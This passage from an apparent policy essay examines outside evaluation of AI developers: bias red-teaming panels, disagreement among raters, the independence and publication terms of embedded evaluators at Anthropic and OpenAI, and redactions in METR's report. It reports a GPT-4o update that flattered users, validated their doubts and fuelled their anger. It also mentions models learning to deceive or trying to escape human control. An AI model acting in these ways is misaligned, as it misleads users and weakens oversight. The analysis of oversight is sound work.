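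An engineer in California would probably not have thought of that scenario. However, many of the prompts told the model to play a prejudiced character, so the success rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether other testers would have found the same problems.

The participants' distress rose sharply during the task, and afterward they thought others viewed their group less favorably, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, even though the study had screened out people at high risk. Developers who want more varied panels will have to pay for such support as well as for the testing.

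Weidinger and colleagues tested whether red teamers are more successful when they belong to the group their attacks target. The 225 red teamers held 8,360 dialogues with a Google model, and members of the targeted group carried out half of the attacks on each group. They were not significantly more successful than people from other groups. Group membership mattered more when people judged the results.

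### Who decides what counts as biased

Annotators who belonged to the group under attack found hate speech in about 50% of the relevant dialogues, compared with 40% for other annotators. A developer could therefore get a lower failure rate from the same dialogues by choosing different annotators.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) studied such differences in more detail. *DICES Dataset* (2023) had gathered safety ratings of chatbot conversations from a large and varied group of people, and the new study extended this approach to images. It recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, defined by combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. At least 20 people rated each of 1,000 images together with the prompt that produced it.

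The average differences were small, but small differences can change the verdict on particular images. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference, and the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57. The researchers simulated a typical safety review by repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, Black, Latino and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 as biased that the comparison panels passed. White panels passed 17 that the comparison panels flagged.

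The study probably exaggerates how often this would happen in practice, because the researchers chose images on which trained raters had disagreed, though the choice of judges matters in just such disputed cases. The trained raters and two automated filters also missed many of the images the varied panel considered biased. All three did better on sexually explicit images, but only the trained raters and one of the filters did better on violent ones. That comparison treats the panel's most common score as correct, which is debatable because a more easily offended judge is not always more accurate.

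Reviewers often disagree even when their backgrounds don't differ. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), three reviewers rated how successful each attack in a sample had been, and there was little agreement between them. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight ways of scoring harmfulness to the same outputs. The choice of method and cutoff could change the measured success rate and, in one comparison, which model appeared safer. A figure such as "5% of answers were biased" therefore means little unless the tester says who judged the answers and by what standard.

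### Who tests for bias, and when

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 on seven subjects, including bias, unequal performance, privacy and environmental cost. A 0 meant the source reported no evaluation of the subject, and a 3 meant it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation properly. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders averaged 2.64.

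Part of this gap probably comes from the method. The researchers found the outside studies by searching for each subject, so these studies always covered it, while a developer's report scored zero for any subject it left out. The scores also measure how much a source disclosed rather than how good the test was, and developers may run tests they don't publish.

The decline in developers' own reporting on bias is harder to dismiss. Their average score fell from 0.94 in the first quarter of 2024 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to 1.09 in the next quarter, but that figure covers only 11 models. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

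Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One said bias was not a priority in the current political climate and called it "something we downplay". The same person said that companies often run only the evaluations that help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation. Others said companies pay more attention to offensive content because it can damage their reputation. This fits the earlier point about individual answers, since a screenshot of one racist joke can embarrass a company, but a two-point difference in error rates isn't visible in any single answer.

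The study left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute because they dealt with other subjects, such as biological weapons. The main gap in coverage is that the outsiders with the best access before release mostly test for severe misuse and loss of control, while most of those who study bias have to wait until a model is public. They also concentrate on popular American and Chinese models, so a less famous model may never get a thorough outside check. The third premise is therefore much weaker for bias than for hacking or weapons.

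### What an audit after release achieved

The best-known outside test for bias examined products already on sale. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen to give a better balance of gender and skin tone than existing collections, and compared each system's error rates across groups.

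The worst system misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none of the three misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The photographs included only about 270 darker-skinned women, which is more than enough to detect a gap of over 30 percentage points but far fewer than the 2,200 cases needed to detect a gap of two points.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*, after all three companies had updated their systems. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The contrast suggests that the audit prompted the named companies to improve and that other companies did not automatically learn from it, though other differences between the companies might explain some of the gap.

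Outsiders with early access and the same photographs could have used this method to find the problem before anyone bought the systems. The researchers found it because they thought to compare these groups and built a balanced test to do so. A red teamer who uploaded a few dozen pictures and noted the mistakes might have concluded only that the systems were sometimes wrong.

This success would be harder to repeat with a chatbot. Each photograph had one answer that the researchers treated as correct, so they could count errors. A chatbot's story or career advice has no single correct version, which again raises the question of who should judge it.

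### Harms that appear only after release

Some harms take longer to develop than any test before release lasts. A person may come to rely emotionally on a chatbot over several months, and a tester who has two weeks with the model cannot reproduce that. The tester can check how the model answers someone who already seems dependent, as OpenAI's clinicians did, but not whether the model makes people dependent.

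Other harms are too rare to show up in a small test. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 5,000 independent conversations has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. A billion conversations would contain about 100,000 examples.

Wide use can also make a small bias more harmful. If one manager slightly prefers applicants from a certain university, other applicants can look for work elsewhere. But when hundreds of employers screen applications with a model that has the same bias, those applicants are at a disadvantage with all of them. Testing the model can reveal the bias, but not how many employers will adopt the model or whether they will overrule its advice. Reuel and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's properties, which developers can often test without knowing how people will use it, from its effects on trust, inequality and work, which depend on that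 use.

New uses are the hardest to predict. A business may connect a general-purpose model to its own records and ask it to rank tenants or patients, a use no tester tried. Monitoring after launch, which Majumdar and colleagues recommend, can catch some of the resulting problems, but it is better at finding dangerous requests than bias. To compare how a system treats different groups, a developer needs to know which group each user belongs to, and users may have good reasons not to share that information.

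### What larger and more varied panels can repair

Adding testers puts a tighter upper limit on how often rare failures could happen, especially if the new testers think differently from the old ones. Testers from other countries and backgrounds can reveal kinds of bias, such as caste bias, that the original list left out. A varied group of judges can also show a developer where its idea of harm differs from other people's.

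Better instructions can help the same number of testers cover a wider range of subjects. Testers who choose their own targets tend to return to familiar ones. Weidinger and colleagues instead gave each tester a randomly generated assignment that specified, for example, which rule to make the model break, what kind of use to imitate and which demographic group to target. This spread the dialogues more evenly across the subjects the researchers wanted to cover.

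No panel is large enough to measure every difference, though. The 30 groups in the study by Rastogi and colleagues combined two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. At 2,200 cases per group, comparing them all on one task would take 66,000 cases. Adding two yes-or-no characteristics, such as having a disability and belonging to a religious minority, would raise this to 120 groups and 264,000 cases. A varied panel also can't settle what a developer should do when panel members disagree, and no member can speak for everyone who shares their background.

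Automated tests can generate that many answers cheaply, but someone still has to judge them. Rastogi and colleagues asked a language model to rate images as a member of each demographic group would, and its ratings correlated at only about 0.23 with those of the real people. The model was small even for 2025. Better ones may come closer, but a developer would need ratings from real people to find out.

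A more promising approach is to have people find problems and then use automated tests to measure how often they occur. IMDA planned for this in Singapore by limiting testers to three prompts per attempt and giving the most points for using only one, because short exchanges are easier to turn into a benchmark. Developers could run such a benchmark on every new model before release. It would still miss any bias the testers had not thought of, and IMDA acknowledges that a handful of experts may not represent all the cultures and languages in their own country.

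## Independence, payment and the freedom to publish

The fourth premise of the argument for outside feedback is that testers are independent and can report what they find. The best evidence on this comes from groups that study severe risks such as loss of control, because most of the terms developers have published apply to those groups rather than to people who test for bias.

### The parts of independence

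An evaluator can be independent in one way and dependent in another. A nonprofit may refuse a developer's money but have no access without the developer's permission. A consulting firm may have a strong contract and no personal ties to the company, yet earn a great deal from other work for it. Asking six narrower questions is therefore more useful: who chooses the evaluator, who pays, who sets the questions, who controls access, who approves publication, and whether the people involved have personal ties.

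In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let embedded evaluators into the company and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The newsletter writer Gyges (2026) rejected that comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argued that METR would not meet the standard for an accountant either. For each of the six questions, the table gives the answer under US rules for bank supervisors and for accountants, and AI developers' answers so far.

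| Question | Auditor of a listed company | Bank examiner | Embedded AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | A committee of independent directors | The government | The developer |
| Who pays? | The company, but the fee can't depend on the result | A government agency, which may fund itself from compulsory fees on banks | Donors or the developer |
| Who sets the questions? | The auditor, following professional standards | The agency, following the law | The evaluator, within a scope agreed with the developer |
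| Who controls access? | The company, but the auditor can refuse to approve the accounts | The agency, which has a legal right to the bank's records | The developer |
| Who approves publication? | Nobody, since the company must publish the auditor's opinion | The agency, which keeps its findings on individual banks confidential | The evaluator, after the developer's redactions |
| What limits personal ties? | Auditors can't own shares in a client, and the lead partner must change every five years | Examiners can't take gifts from banks they examine, and senior ones must wait a year before joining a bank they recently oversaw | Contracts and voluntary disclosure |

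Auditors are paid by the companies they check, which looks like a serious conflict of interest. In 2002, Congress wrote many of the rules that reduce this danger, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved the misleading accounts of Enron, an energy company that also paid the firm millions for consulting. An auditor can no longer keep a client's books or design its financial systems. A listed company also needs an auditor's opinion, so an auditor who can't see the records can put strong pressure on the company by threatening to withhold one.

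Bank examiners publish almost nothing about individual banks, but their agencies can order a bank to change its practices. Embedded AI evaluators cannot order an AI company to change, so their influence depends mainly on what they can tell the public. Limits on publication therefore weaken them far more than secrecy weakens bank examiners.

### What OpenAI's contracts allowed in 2025

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One excerpt lets testers use their work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, it discloses no confidential information without OpenAI's written permission, and OpenAI approves it in writing before publication.

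The agreement defines confidential information broadly, to include the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date and anything the tester created or discovered by using that model. A tester who found a serious fault in a model that OpenAI then decided to use only inside the company would need OpenAI's permission to mention the fault. Another clause makes the terms of the agreement confidential, which could stop a tester from telling readers what the agreement forbade.

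Another, less restrictive excerpt ends confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets and lets researchers publish results from models already on general release. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual testers may have worked under different terms.

OpenAI says its review is meant to protect confidential information and check facts. Both purposes are reasonable, but the excerpts don't restrict OpenAI to those grounds. The universities that studied GPT-2 in 2019 were better protected on this point because OpenAI could withhold its approval only for safety reasons.

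In at least one case, OpenAI's review had little effect. Asked about METR's report on its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Sato listed three omissions: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said these omissions didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and considered such a review reasonable for a report that was not meant as formal oversight. That defence is fair for the GPT-5 review but doesn't apply to the embedded evaluators of 2026, whose work companies have presented as a form of public accountability.

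### Who pays the evaluator

OpenAI offers to pay its testers regardless of what they find. METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. It acknowledges on its website that companies have provided it with access and tokens for evaluations, research and engineering.

Tokens that METR uses to test a developer's model are not payment, just as a desk that a company lends its auditor is not payment. Tokens for METR's other research are different, because METR would otherwise have to buy them. Gyges objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell and may be worth millions of dollars. Without published figures, it is hard to tell how much METR would lose if a developer took offence and stopped supplying them.

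METR could probably survive the loss, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page. Donations make an evaluator independent of the developer only if the donors have no stake in the developer either, and Gyges also questions whether this condition is met.

Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluation. Payment alone shouldn't disqualify Accenture, since auditors also work for fees, but Accenture also has a commercial interest in Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a business group with a practice built around Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would receive training on it. A damaging evaluation could make it harder for Accenture to sell its own services.

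Anthropic requires evaluators not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet that requirement, because it is a huge firm with many other clients. It is harder to see how it meets the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they assess. Auditors are banned from keeping their clients' books for a similar reason, which is that a firm should not have to choose between an honest report and its other income from the same client.

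### The embedded arrangements of autumn 2026

Embedding evaluators at the developer is meant to reveal problems that tests of a final checkpoint miss. It gives them much more to examine, but also makes them depend on the developer for desks, computers and building access.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company gave six METR staff equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can require redactions, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it cannot veto METR's conclusions.

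A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups. All four can publish, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Its protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research describes its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its terms in its announcement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for METR and for Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

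| Evaluator | Staff, duration and pay | Access | Contact with employees | Redaction and delay | Right to disclose limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff; no payment, but free tokens | Internal tools, nearly as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Interviews | Anthropic can redact but not veto | Can disclose whether redactions affected its findings |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic pays | – | – | – | – |
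| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Approved employees; others only after involving OpenAI | OpenAI can request both, but can't redact a finding just for being unfavourable | Can explain how redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | No cash payment | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | OpenAI can request both | – |
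| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; no payment | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | – | OpenAI can request both; no results on internal-only models | Can report which requests for access OpenAI refused |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI can request both | – |

Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". This is an improvement on a contract whose terms are confidential. If readers know that OpenAI refused an evaluator certain records, they can treat the evaluator's conclusion with more caution. Otherwise, they may take a lack of reported problems to mean that there were none.

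Apollo Research's rule on conversations is more restrictive. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule prevents rumours from appearing as findings, but it makes it harder to publish problems that leave no record and that only an employee would know about.

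If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal first to its contact at the company, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's management can't keep a bad result from the committee, because the committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, including any results on internal-only models and anything OpenAI has removed from the public version.

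Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, who plan to use its findings to make their models safer, though it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may give OpenAI excellent feedback, but the public should not treat its involvement as independent confirmation that the models are safe.

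### Altman's pledge and the terms that followed

On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". The November terms fall short of this. Transluce said in its announcement that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their own blind spots. An evaluator with a long list of documents may not realise that the most important one is missing, but an employee may know immediately.

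OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

These are good reasons to start with a pilot. Opening every internal conversation to outsiders would expose much private and irrelevant material. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027. But standards were just as lacking in September, when Altman promised more. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the November programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

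Anthropic has come closer to keeping its own promise. But METR's access there still depends on the company's consent, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who feel safe talking to them. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

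*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the fired team members as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

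Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI published a four-page letter on October 8. They denied any wrongdoing in their communication with METR and denied telling The Information about concerns over OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that they addressed the letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council.

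Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it had fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her it had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. The Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Balesni thought OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

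OpenAI disputed this account. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees in detail. The researchers have an interest in defending their conduct, and no outsider has seen the whole record.

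The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right, though. If staff believe that a colleague lost his job for talking to an evaluator, and don't know what he did wrong, their safest choice is to tell evaluators as little as possible. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI included METR in its November programme, so the first fear has not come true. The list of employees approved to speak to Apollo Research is consistent with the second fear, but it could also protect staff by making clear who may speak. OpenAI could strengthen this protection by publishing what employees may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

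### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR's report on how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic is the best test so far of what an evaluator with deep access can tell the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which ran from August 12 to October 29. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and the use of AI. The access exceeded METR's expectations, according to Brinsa, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

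Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result, but not to open-ended research.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast this number had risen before and after October 2025:

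| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

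The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or method, so it makes the main estimate look more certain than it is. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

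Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the acceleration came from AI. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait weeks for a training run, so a large gain for one person can become a much smaller gain for the company.

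For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table was difficult to produce because describing some of the redactions would have revealed the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

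METR had not faced this problem to the same extent before. In its spring report on four developers, METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The later assessment was harder to publish because evidence about how quickly a company can improve its models also indicates how its competitors could do the same.

### The case for secrecy and the case for open evidence

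Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because it could help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive, as with details of computing power and training. As a substitute for publication, it gives evaluators deep access so that they can examine what the public can't. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that the redactions in METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds.

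This is a stronger reason for redaction than ordinary commercial secrecy. If AI is speeding up its own development dangerously, publishing how it does so could make the danger worse. But redacting those details also benefits Anthropic, and it withholds the evidence the public would need to judge the danger. The more useful AI becomes for research, the more valuable that evidence is to competitors, and the stronger the case for redacting it.

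In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued for more openness six weeks before METR published. Cotra had worked on METR's Hugging Face report but wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Outside evaluators should therefore, in Cotra's view, produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible.

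Cotra gives three benefits of doing so. Companies could learn from each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to arrange privately between competitors. Scientists outside the industry could join the debate over safety standards, and they would weigh speed against safety differently because they gain less from speed. Readers could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, a careful investigation and a careless one look much alike, and a company can choose a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing.

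The first benefit concerns safety methods, which companies have less reason to hide than methods of making AI more capable. A developer could publish how it monitors its agents and still protect details of how it trains them. But a description of a training run can reveal both how a model learned to deceive and how it became so capable. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time will prevent perfect openness. METR's own Hugging Face report described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

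The November assessment partly failed by Cotra's standard, though METR could not have prevented this by writing a better report. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

### Is METR independent enough to trust?

METR's independence matters a great deal if readers have to rely on its judgement. Gyges argues that METR isn't independent, and gives three further objections to treating it as a check on Anthropic.

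One concern about independence is personal ties between evaluators and AI company employees. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and that such ties would also matter if the accountant's managers had them.

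Gyges then examines METR's funding. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which had funding from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of nonprofit work on AI. Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR seems to have mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, but it received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects this money was always likely to reach METR, but concedes there is no proof.

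The other objections are about staff and power. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so METR could not even record everything Anthropic does. Anthropic can also take away any authority METR has, whereas a company can't opt out of oversight that the law requires. METR's staff know that Anthropic could remove them if they became too troublesome.

The point about power is the hardest to answer, because METR's right to publish, though valuable, doesn't oblige Anthropic to let METR return for another assessment. The point about staff is partly right. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size. But an evaluator can answer one question well without watching everything, just as an auditor checks only a sample of transactions.

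Gyges shows that METR has conflicts of interest, but not that they have changed its conclusions. METR's reviews of two Anthropic risk reports suggest that these conflicts have not made it timid. METR (2026) found the evidence in the February report inadequate, and METR disagreed with the August report about the company's early warning threshold. But a reviewer on friendly terms with Anthropic could also make such criticisms publicly. Both times METR accepted that the risk of a catastrophe was low, so it remains unclear what it would do with a finding that threatened Anthropic's business.

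Several of these problems have practical remedies. METR could hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, as Gyges suggests. It could also keep staff with close ties to a company off that company's assessments. A pooled fund or a government could pay evaluators and assign them to developers, so that developers could not choose their own.

### Weighing a conclusion without its evidence

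In METR's assessment, reasonable methods of analyzing the published benchmark data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. METR's more definite estimate of about two times therefore depends partly on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic also chose which evidence to remove. If the most persuasive signs of acceleration were also the most valuable to competitors, the published evidence may make the acceleration look less certain than it is.

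A finding that embarrasses the developer is more credible, because the evaluator had reasons to avoid it. But a finding that research had accelerated was not especially awkward for Anthropic, because Amodei had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building its successors. METR's disagreement over the warning threshold is better evidence that it could publish an unwelcome conclusion.

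How much the redactions should lower a reader's confidence in a conclusion depends on how much the reader trusts the evaluator. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the pace of improvement has doubled, and that a reliable evaluator would report a doubling 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. A report of a doubling should then raise the reader's confidence to 80%. But suppose the reader also sees a one-in-four chance that the evaluator is unreliable, because of carelessness or friendship, and would report a doubling half the time whether or not it were real. The same report should then raise the reader's confidence only to 72.5%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why redaction is a reason to discount a conclusion rather than ignore it.

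A second evaluator could restore some of the lost confidence without publishing any secrets. If another group with the same chance of being unreliable read the redacted evidence and agreed, the reader's confidence should rise to about 87%. This works only if the two groups make their mistakes independently, which is less likely if they share donors, friends and an office. Auditing has a comparable safeguard: the 2002 US law also created a board to inspect accounting firms' work. An AI developer could similarly let a second group, which the first had no part in choosing, read everything and publish one sentence on whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

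## Whether the feedback changes what is released

The fifth premise of the argument for outside feedback is that developers act on what outsiders report. A developer can release a system unchanged even if the evaluator had deep access, took no money from the developer and published everything it found. Most of the outsiders described so far can only advise, so whether the premise holds depends mainly on the developer's willingness to act on their advice.

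### Four degrees of authority

Advice leaves the developer free to do as it likes, and it owes the adviser no explanation. OpenAI's well-being council works on these terms.

Some advisers are entitled to a written answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other accidents but cannot order anyone to change anything. But when it sends the secretary of transportation a recommendation, the secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily when it gave reasons for rejecting some of its reviewers' recommendations on gpt-oss.

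A reviewer with the power to delay can hold up a decision for a limited time. Companies planning a large merger in the United States, for example, usually have to wait at least 30 days while competition authorities examine it. If the authorities still object after that, they have to ask a court to stop the merger. The US executive order of June 2026 gives the government no power to delay a release, because taking part is voluntary.

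A veto can stop a release permanently. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it, so a slow regulator keeps the medicine off the market. Other regulators can block a product, but companies don't need their approval before selling it. If these regulators are slow or short of staff, a dangerous product can go on sale.

### Why rejected advice is hard to see

Developers write most of the public accounts of what outsiders advised. They can point to the results of advice they adopted, such as a new filter, and reporting it makes them look responsive. Rejected advice usually leaves no trace, and a confidentiality agreement may stop the adviser from mentioning it. If a developer adopted 10 of 50 recommendations and published those 10 along with one refusal, readers would think it had followed 10 of 11.

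Readers tend to learn about neglected advice from journalists. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reported that a suggestion from a study by OpenAI and MIT "fell by the wayside" for months. Reports like this are a poor basis for estimating how often developers ignore advice, because journalists mostly hear about cases that made somebody angry.

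Even adopted advice may have changed nothing, since the developer might have been planning the same change already. To judge how much difference outsiders made, a reader would need a list of every recommendation, with the following details:

- what the adviser recommended, when, and for which version of the system
- how serious the adviser considered the problem
- what the developer already knew and planned to do
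- what the developer did, and its reasons for any refusal
- whether the adviser checked the repair before release

OpenAI's record for gpt-oss comes closest. The last item on the list would have drawn attention to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released before the UK's AI Security Institute could verify the repaired safeguards. A developer could withhold details that might help an attacker and still publish how many recommendations it had withheld and how serious they were.

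### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite doubts among its testers, then withdrew it within days. The testers were OpenAI staff rather than outside experts, but the case shows in unusual detail how a company weighs testers' unease against good test scores.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

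Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Staff who specialise in the model's behaviour also talked to it. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

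OpenAI relied on its metrics over its testers' impressions and launched the update. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The outsiders in this case were the trial users, and their feedback supported the wrong decision. People often like being flattered, so asking more users the same question would probably have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake. Feedback can change a release for the worse if the developer treats users' approval as a sign that the system is safe.

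OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy. It also promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the trial results looked good. That could help outsiders too, because red teamers and clinicians often produce the same kind of evidence, but OpenAI did not say how strong a doubt must be to stop a launch.

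### The well-being council and adult mode

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI introduced its well-being council. Hours later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The post surprised OpenAI employees, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

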